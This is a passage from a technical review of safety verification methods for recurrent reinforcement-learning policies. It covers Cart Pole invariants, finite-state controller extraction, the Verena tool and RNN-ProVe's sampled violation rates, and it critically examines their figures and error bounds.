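In the Cart Pole experiments, the algorithm for invariants checked whether the cart always stays near the centre and the pole always stays within a given angle of upright. The policy with 16 units failed for all four angles tested, from π/40 to π/10, and each refutation took about 2 or 3 seconds. The policy with two layers of 16 units passed for all four, in less than 12 seconds each. These results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion, because the original equations contain sines and cosines.

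The proof for the tightest angle, π/40 or 4.5 degrees, is puzzling. Hosseini and colleagues attribute it to the shrinking set, but that set starts with every state, including a pole that leans by 24 degrees and is still falling. The search ran for at most nine rounds, which is 0.18 seconds in the standard version of the task, and no policy could bring such a pole almost upright in that time. Perhaps they started with a narrower set than the published algorithm does. The refutations are easier to trust because anyone can replay a failing run.

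For Pendulum, a bounded query can prove "eventually upright" if every run reaches the upright position within the steps the query covers. The policy with a single layer of 10 units did worst of the three tested.

### Replacing the hidden state by a finite list

If the environment and the memory both have few enough states, a computer can list every pair of environment state and memory state that occurs. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) makes this possible by converting a recurrent policy into a finite-state controller, which is a table with a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine how likely each action is, and the node, the action and the next observation determine the next node.

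In a small example, the number of nodes determines whether a controller meets its requirement. An agent starts in one of three states that look identical to it, each with probability 1/3, and can go up or down. It must reach a goal with a probability of at least 90%. A controller with one node that always goes up reaches the goal only a third of the time. A controller with two nodes can meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

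To extract a controller from a trained network, Carr and colleagues insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This gives at most 3ᴮ codes, or 6,561 for B = 8. They then simulate the modified policy and record how the code changes after each action and observation. The codes that occur become the controller's memory nodes.

Combining the controller with a finite environment whose probabilities are known gives a Markov chain, a system that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. Each state pairs an environment state with a memory node. Existing software can find all the reachable pairs and compute the probability that each one leads to a violation.

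If the probability of success is too low, Carr and colleagues examine the pairs responsible. Where the controller chooses almost at random, the network was probably trained on too few similar situations, so they train it on more. Where the choices are clear-cut but wrong, they allow more memory nodes.

The guarantee applies to the table, and Carr and colleagues state that it doesn't directly carry over to the recurrent network. The network may act differently in two hidden states that have the same code. The simulation may also miss rare transitions, in which case the table has no successor for them. A proof about the network would have to show that all hidden states with the same code lead to the same behaviour, which the method doesn't attempt. An engineer who wants the guarantee can deploy the table instead of the network.

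In one task, an agent had to cross a square grid without hitting a moving obstacle or any fixed ones. On a 4-by-4 grid, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92, and an existing tool that computes controllers directly reached 0.93. On a 5-by-5 grid, that tool ran out of memory, while the extracted controller reached 0.95. The largest grid that Carr and colleagues completed was 30 by 30, with about 4 million states in the model. After 17 hours of computation, the controller succeeded there with probability 0.97, which does not prove it safe because it still fails 3% of the time. All of these probabilities are exact for the model.

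*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* objects that such discretization grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state, so it suits only small networks. The paper's own method instead learns from sampled runs which hidden states are feasible. In the method of Carr and colleagues, the number of possible codes depends on B, which the user chooses. A small B limits the table, but if the network has a large hidden state, it may merge many memories that should stay separate. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues continue research on such controllers in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

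### A memory with a known meaning

In *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027) present Verena, a tool that builds a new controller rather than checking a trained policy. It works out what each value of the controller's memory implies about the environment.

In the main example, a robot moves one unit to the right per step towards a wall at position 7. The wall has openings at heights between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3. The robot starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6 and can change it by up to 1 per step. It receives information about its height only once, from a beacon at position 1. The reading is either exactly 1 too high or exactly 1 too low, and the robot can't tell which.

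The controller stores the reading as w and adds every later change of height to it. The true height is then always either w − 1 or w + 1. If the robot steers w to 1.5, its height is 0.5 or 2.5. Both heights are inside an opening, so the robot passes the wall without determining which is correct.

The statement "the height is w − 1 or w + 1" is an epistemic support relation, which lists the environment states compatible with each memory value. A looser relation, that the height lies anywhere between w − 1 and w + 1, also holds in every run, but for w = 1.5 it includes a height of 1.5, where there is solid wall. A proof that used it would fail because of a spurious collision.

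To prove a controller safe, Pan and colleagues combine this relation with a set of winning memories, from which the controller can stay safe forever. Three conditions must hold:

- The initial memory is winning and compatible with every starting state.
- No bad state is compatible with a winning memory.
- If the memory is winning and the environment is in a compatible state, then after any possible step the new memory is winning and compatible with the new state.

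The set of all pairs of a winning memory and a compatible state is therefore an invariant that contains no bad states. In the example, the robot at position x has 7 − x changes of height left, so between the beacon and the wall, w is winning if it lies between x − 6 and 9 − x. At position 5, this range is −1 to 4.

Verena first looks for a suitable memory by exploring all histories up to a certain length and computing a formula for the states possible after each one. Many of these formulas differ only in their constants. For example, after a beacon reading of 1.5, the possible heights are 1.5 − 1 and 1.5 + 1, and after a reading of 2.5 they are 2.5 − 1 and 2.5 + 1. Verena replaces the changing constant with a variable, which becomes the memory w.

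Verena then solves a game over memory values. In each round, the controller chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation that some compatible state could produce. The controller then chooses a new memory value, which must be compatible with every state that could have resulted. Verena starts with all memory values that have at least one compatible state and whose compatible states are all safe. It repeatedly removes those from which the controller can't be sure of reaching another remaining value. The values left when no more can be removed form the winning set.

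If no suitable initial memory remains, Verena starts again with longer histories. If it finds that no controller can stay safe even for the length explored, this proves the task impossible. The search may also run forever, since even games with full information are undecidable when they have infinitely many states.

### What Verena solved, and what its controllers remember

Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 tasks in drone flight, robot navigation, lander descent and congestion control, all with real-valued states and actions. Twenty of the tasks had a solution and ten did not. Verena answered 29 correctly within the 300-second limit, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. It missed one of the ten congestion-control tasks.

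They also ran restricted versions of the tool on these 30 tasks and 15 others that have only finitely many actions:

| Version of the tool | Solved, of 45 | Congestion control, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Verena | 44 | 9 |
| Memory holds only the last observation | 22 | 3 |
| Memory holds the last two observations | 27 | 3 |
| Memory holds the last three observations | 27 | 3 |
| Every memory value with a compatible state counts as winning | 15 | 3 |
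| Every safe state is compatible with every memory value | 6 | 1 |

In the last row, the memory carries no information about the environment, so the row corresponds to a free start restricted to safe states. A window helps much more, but extending it from two observations to three solved no additional tasks.

Two of the congestion-control tasks show what information a fixed window can lack. A sender must find an unknown, constant bandwidth. It may never exceed the bandwidth by more than one unit, and it must keep raising its rate until it reaches the bandwidth. In one version, the sender sees immediately whether packets were lost. Verena's controller stores a lower and an upper limit for the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is 5.5, the controller raises its rate in steps of one unit until it loses packets at 6. These results establish that the bandwidth is above 5 and at most 6, and the controller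 keeps sending at 6. This causes permanent packet loss, which the requirement allows because the excess is less than one unit. The limits stay in memory forever, whereas a fixed window would eventually drop the observations that established them.

In the other version, news of a loss arrives one round late. Storing two limits is no longer enough, because the controller may have tried a rate whose result is still unknown. Verena's controller therefore also stores that rate and repeats it until the result arrives, so it raises its rate only every second round.

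The conditions for a safe controller take its action rule and memory update as given, so in principle they also apply to a trained recurrent policy, but someone would first have to find the support relation. Verena's controllers had a median of two memory variables and a maximum of seven, not counting the current observation, and the tool derived each variable's meaning from a model of the environment. The Lunar Lander policy of Hosseini and colleagues has 64 hidden numbers, and training provides no description of which positions and velocities occur with which values.

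## Grid navigation and box pushing: how many violations come from impossible memories

Running a recurrent policy lets us record which hidden states occur in which situations. RNN-ProVe, which Marzari and Marchesini published in May 2026 in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses such recordings to learn which memories are realizable. It then estimates how often the policy acts badly from those memories. The experiments repeat the estimate with unrestricted hidden states to measure how much this distorts the result.

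### One observation, many memories

When a robot stands directly in front of an obstacle and its sensor detects the obstacle, a deterministic policy without memory always makes the same decision. A recurrent policy may turn away after one history and drive forward after another, so a check has to cover every memory the robot can have when it arrives there.

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues puts this question formally. For a policy f, an observation o and a set Y of unsafe outputs, a violation exists if

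f(h, o) ∈ Y for some h ∈ H*

Here H* contains the realizable hidden states ("feasible" in the survey). If h can instead be any hidden state in the range H, the query has a free start.

As written, the formula doesn't require that h and o can occur together. For example, a robot that has just crossed open ground has a realizable memory, but it may be unable to enter a narrow corridor with that memory. RNN-ProVe is stricter because it fixes an environment state s and considers only memories that the agent can have in s.

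Since the check concerns a single decision, the answer depends entirely on which memories it admits.

### Why counting is harder than finding

A SAT answer is the same whether one memory leads to a bad decision or nearly all of them do. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts the inputs that violate a requirement. Its toy network has two inputs between 0 and 1. Rounded to two decimals, these give 10,201 combinations, of which 8,951 violate the requirement, a violation rate of 87.7%. The exact algorithm uses a solver to check whether a region contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the region and checks each half the same way. It then adds up the sizes of the regions in which every input is a violation.

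This can take very many queries, and the paper proves that the problem is #P-complete. A #P problem requires counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than only deciding whether one exists. A standard example is counting the true/false assignments to a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. For any such formula, one can build a network whose violating inputs correspond one to one to these assignments, so a fast method for counting violations would also count the assignments.

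Counting violations is also #P-hard for recurrent policies. Marzari and Marchesini fix the observation and treat the hidden state, the policy's memory, as the input. The policy is then an ordinary network for a single decision, so counting its violating memories is at least as hard as counting violating inputs. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that the problem would remain hard even if we knew exactly which memories were feasible.

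Exact counting is hard, but random sampling can estimate a share to within a percentage point, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the network's size.

### Learning which memories are feasible

RNN-ProVe works in five steps:

1. While the agent trains, record pairs of an environment state and the hidden state that the agent had there.
2. Train a classifier to predict, for any pair (s, h), whether the agent can have memory h in state s.
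3. For the state s under study, draw hidden states uniformly from their whole range.
4. Discard those that the classifier rejects.
5. Give the policy the observation from s together with each remaining hidden state, and count the bad decisions.

The violation rate is the number of bad decisions divided by the number of accepted memories.

The classifier is a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. Agents only visit feasible pairs, but the classifier also needs examples of infeasible ones, and the choice of these examples affects where it draws the boundary. If they all lie far from the recorded memories, the classifier can get a nearly perfect test score without learning anything about the difficult cases between those memories and the infeasible examples.

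### A million memories with and without the filter

In the navigation task, an agent has to get from the top-left corner of a grid to the bottom-right. Obstacles fill about 20% of the cells. The agent sees only the cells next to its own, so many places look alike and it has to remember where it has been. A violation is a move that leads to a collision. Marzari and Marchesini used GRU policies with 4, 8 or 12 hidden units, depending on the grid, and trained ten policies per task.

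They drew a million hidden states for each grid and calculated the violation rate over all of them, then over only those that the classifier accepted. The last column of the table is approximate because it follows from the other figures, which are averages over policies.

| Grid | Violation rate, unfiltered | Memories accepted | Violation rate, filtered | Share of all violations with a rejected memory |
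|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 23.87% | 127,359 | 1.42% | 99.2% |
| 8×8 | 21.24% | 110,293 | 13.37% | 93.1% |
| 16×16 | 4.94% | 127,015 | 0.79% | 98.0% |

On the 4×4 grid, about 238,700 of the million hidden states led to a bad decision, but the classifier labeled only about 1,800 of these, less than 1%, as feasible memories.

The last column is easy to misread because the classifier rejects 87–89% of all samples, so even a filter that rejected memories at random would remove 87–89% of the violations. Comparing the violation rates among rejected and accepted memories is more informative. On the 4×4 grid they are 27.1% and 1.4%, so impossible memories are far more likely to cause a collision. On the 8×8 grid they are 22.2% and 13.4%, a much smaller difference. Most violations on the 8×8 grid also come from rejected memories, but the policies there seem to have a real problem, which would be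 missed if all the violations were dismissed as artefacts of the free start.

On a map of the 8×8 grid, the failures cluster in particular cells near obstacles. The policies had performed well in training, and their average reward did not reveal this weakness.

### How far the comparison with an exact method goes

Marzari and Marchesini also computed the violating volume exactly by adapting an existing verifier for recurrent networks, which bounds a network's outputs by linear functions. This verifier also needs a feasibility test, and they could provide an exact one for the 4×4 grid. The violation rate was 1.44% with the exact test and 1.43% with the learned classifier, and RNN-ProVe's estimate was 1.42%. This is good evidence that the classifier works for a policy with four hidden units on this grid.

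For the 8×8 grid, the verifier had to use the learned classifier to filter memories. It found a violation rate of 13.01%, compared with RNN-ProVe's 13.37%. Because both figures rely on the same classifier, their agreement shows that the sampling is accurate, but not that the accepted memories can occur. Three classifiers trained from different random starting values also gave almost the same rates, but if they learned from the same recordings, they probably make the same mistakes.

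RNN-ProVe was much faster than the exact computation, which took about 220 seconds for the 4×4 grid and 17.5 minutes for the 8×8 grid, and had not finished the 16×16 grid after 45 minutes. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds for a million samples on any of the grids. That can't include training the classifier, which took 1,000 passes through the data but is needed only once per policy.

### Two agents and a box

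In the second task, two agents must push a large box to a goal. The box moves only if both push at the same time, and each agent sees only the cell in front of it. The requirement is that both agents choose to push when they stand in front of the box. With a million samples, the violation rate was 1.18% on a 10×10 grid with 16 hidden units per agent, and 1.73% on a 20×20 grid with 32 units per agent.

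There are no unfiltered rates for this task, so the effect of impossible memories is unknown. The number of accepted memories also doesn't grow as expected with the number of samples. On the 10×10 grid, the classifiers accepted 20,320 of 100,000 samples but only 41,061 of a million. On the 20×20 grid, they accepted 32,413 and 65,027. If the samples come from the same range and the classifiers don't change, ten times as many samples should give about ten times as many accepted memories, as they do in the navigation task. Here they gave only about twice as many, so the sampling or counting must have been different in the larger runs.

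For a team, each agent can be checked separately, according to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, since one agent with a violating feasible memory is enough for a team violation. Separate checks can establish whether a team violation is possible, but not how often violations occur. If each of two agents fails with 1% of its memories, at least one of them fails in between 1% and 2% of cases, depending on how often they fail together. Measuring the team's rate requires sampling pairs of memories that the same run can produce.

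### How many samples the error bound requires

RNN-ProVe reports each rate with a margin of error ε and a probability δ that the true value lies outside it. The margin has three parts: the classifier's error rate on test data, the uncertainty about that error rate, and the uncertainty from sampling memories. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to be from the true mean, gives the number of samples for each of the last two parts:

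n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε and δ are now the shares of the total margin and total risk allotted to that part.

Marzari and Marchesini give an example with a total margin of 5% and 99.9% confidence. The classifier is wrong on 1% of its test data, which leaves 2% for each of the other parts, and each may fail with a probability of 0.0005. The required number is

ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.02²) = ln(4000) / 0.0008 ≈ 10,368

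for the test set and again for the accepted memories. The paper prints ln(2000), which would give about 9,500, but its result of 10,362 is nearly right. If the classifier accepts one sample in eight, as in the navigation task, RNN-ProVe has to draw about 83,000 hidden states to obtain that many accepted ones.

For the runs with a million samples, the margins at 99% confidence are 1.0 percentage points on the 4×4 grid, 1.05 on the 8×8 grid and 2.61 on the 16×16 grid. Marzari and Marchesini describe the violation rate on the 16×16 grid as below 1%. Their estimate is 0.79%, but the margin allows a rate of up to 3.4%.

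### What the theorem measures

The theorem behind these margins concerns a different quantity from the rates in the table. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − v| ≤ ε

where p̂ is the violation rate among accepted memories and v is the share of the whole memory space that is both feasible and violating. These two numbers have different denominators. On the 4×4 grid, 1.42% of 127,359 accepted memories is about 0.18% of the million samples. The difference, 1.24 points, is already larger than the margin of 1.0. On the 8×8 grid, 13.37% of the accepted memories is only about 1.5% of all samples, a difference of nearly 12 points with a margin of 1.05. Unless the classifier is far less accurate than its test results suggest, the theorem can't be true of the reported rates.

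One fix is to report violating accepted memories as a share of all samples. The proof then compares quantities on the same basis, but the result is hard to interpret because a policy can get a low rate just by having a large range of impossible memories.

The other repair keeps the violation rate among accepted memories and enlarges the error margin. If the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of a million samples, those 10,000 mistakes make up almost 8% of the roughly 127,000 accepted memories on the 4×4 grid. They can therefore shift the violation rate by up to eight percentage points. The 16×16 grid is the most exposed, because the classifier's test error of 1.64% would mean 16,400 mistakes in a million samples, while the accepted memories contain only about 1,000 violations.

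The word "volume" also causes a problem, because an agent in a grid world can receive only finitely many different observations. Runs of limited length from one initial memory therefore produce only finitely many hidden states, which have no volume, so v is zero for every policy. The classifier accepts about an eighth of the memory space, so almost all of the hidden states it accepts must be near realizable ones but not realizable themselves. A policy usually acts the same way on two neighbouring hidden states, but not where it switches from one action to another, so a violation from an accepted memory may still be spurious. Rounding the hidden states to a coarse grid would give each of them some volume, but the rate would then depend on how coarse the grid is.

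### Memories that training missed, and memories it left behind

The proof also assumes that the classifier's error rate on held-out data is its error rate on the memories it filters. Hoeffding's inequality justifies this only if both come from the same distribution. But the held-out pairs come from the same collection as the training data, while RNN-ProVe draws the memories it filters uniformly from the whole range, including regions that no recorded run came near. A classifier that is right on 99.97% of the held-out pairs can be right much less often on those memories.

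High confidence would not be reassuring either. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers almost always give confident answers on such distant inputs. A GRU's hidden state normally stays within a fixed range, which limits how far a sample can be from the training data, but when the feasible region is small, much of that range is still unfamiliar. Measuring the error on uniform samples requires knowing which of them are feasible, and only the 4×4 grid had an exact test for this.

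If the classifier accepts an impossible memory, the violation rate may include spurious violations. If it rejects a memory that training never produced but deployment can, it may hide a real violation. For example, if an agent trained on short episodes gets stuck in a dead end for much longer after deployment, its hidden state may drift to values that no recording contains, and the classifier would probably reject them. An invariant contains every memory that occurs, so it can't hide a violation in this way. Marzari and Marchesini assume that broad exploration during training covers the feasible memories, and the close agreement on the 4×4 grid supports that assumption for that grid.

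Training also produces memories that the finished policy never would, because the agent tries moves it later learns to avoid. If the map is fixed, every move succeeds and the finished policy always picks its highest-rated action, then every run from the top-left corner is the same. Only the memories from that run can occur in deployment, and running the policy once would show whether it collides. The violation rates instead describe how the policy would act if a disturbance had brought it to a cell by another route. Marzari and Marchesini read them as a sign of how well a policy copes with noisy or unpredictable interactions. The rates still don't give the probability of a collision, because uniform sampling weights common and rare memories equally.

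Some recorded memories may not match any route. The network's weights change during training, so the same observations produce different hidden states at the beginning and at the end. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues) studies this problem for agents that learn from stored experience, and calls these outdated memories stale. A classifier trained on stale pairs may accept hidden states that the final network can't produce after any history. An engineer can avoid this by storing the observations and actions instead, running them through the final network, and recording the resulting hidden states.

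### When an estimate is enough

The case for probabilistic answers is partly practical, since exact computation already failed for a policy with 12 hidden units and real agents have many more. The survey by Marzari and colleagues reports a similar contrast for policies without memory. On an aircraft benchmark called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all unsafe inputs, while two probabilistic methods found about 90% of them in less than a second, with errors of at most 0.06%. Unlike a SAT result, a rate can also be used to rank two policies that both have violations, or to show where more training would help.

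However, an estimate of zero doesn't rule out violations as an UNSAT result would. If one accepted memory in 10,000 leads to a collision, a sample of 10,368 has a 35% chance of containing no such memory. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the sampling margin, so reducing that margin from 2 points to 0.1 takes 400 times as many samples, or about 4 million accepted memories. More samples don't reduce the classifier's error, which remains part of the total margin.

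Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations take a lot of computation to estimate, and that for very small problems, listing all feasible histories may be simpler than sampling. RNN-ProVe also requires discrete states, actions and observations. For continuous ones, they suggest rounding the values or enclosing the feasible memories in a conservative approximation, which would bring back some impossible memories.

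Two of RNN-ProVe's three authors wrote the survey, which appeared two months later. It still treats feasible histories as an open problem: how to characterize them without listing them all or using an approximation so wide that it produces spurious violations. It also raises the question of what a verification requirement should look like when a decision depends on the past.

A learned filter could also be part of an exact query. *VeriFlow* (2024) does this for image classifiers, using a model of the training data to restrict which images the verifier searches. For a handwritten-digit classifier, the counterexamples found with this restriction look like real sevens and eights, and are more representative of real inputs than those found without it. The restriction can also select unusual inputs, to check that a classifier isn't overconfident about them. This test would be useful for a feasibility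 classifier too.

For a recurrent policy, the solver would search for a hidden state that the feasibility classifier accepts and that makes the policy act badly. If both networks use ReLU, the query splits into linear cases that existing solvers can handle, but a GRU's smooth gates would need approximation. An UNSAT result would rule out bad actions for every hidden state the classifier accepts, not just a sample. It wouldn't cover hidden states that can occur but that the classifier rejects. Lowering the acceptance threshold would include more of those, but also more impossible ones.
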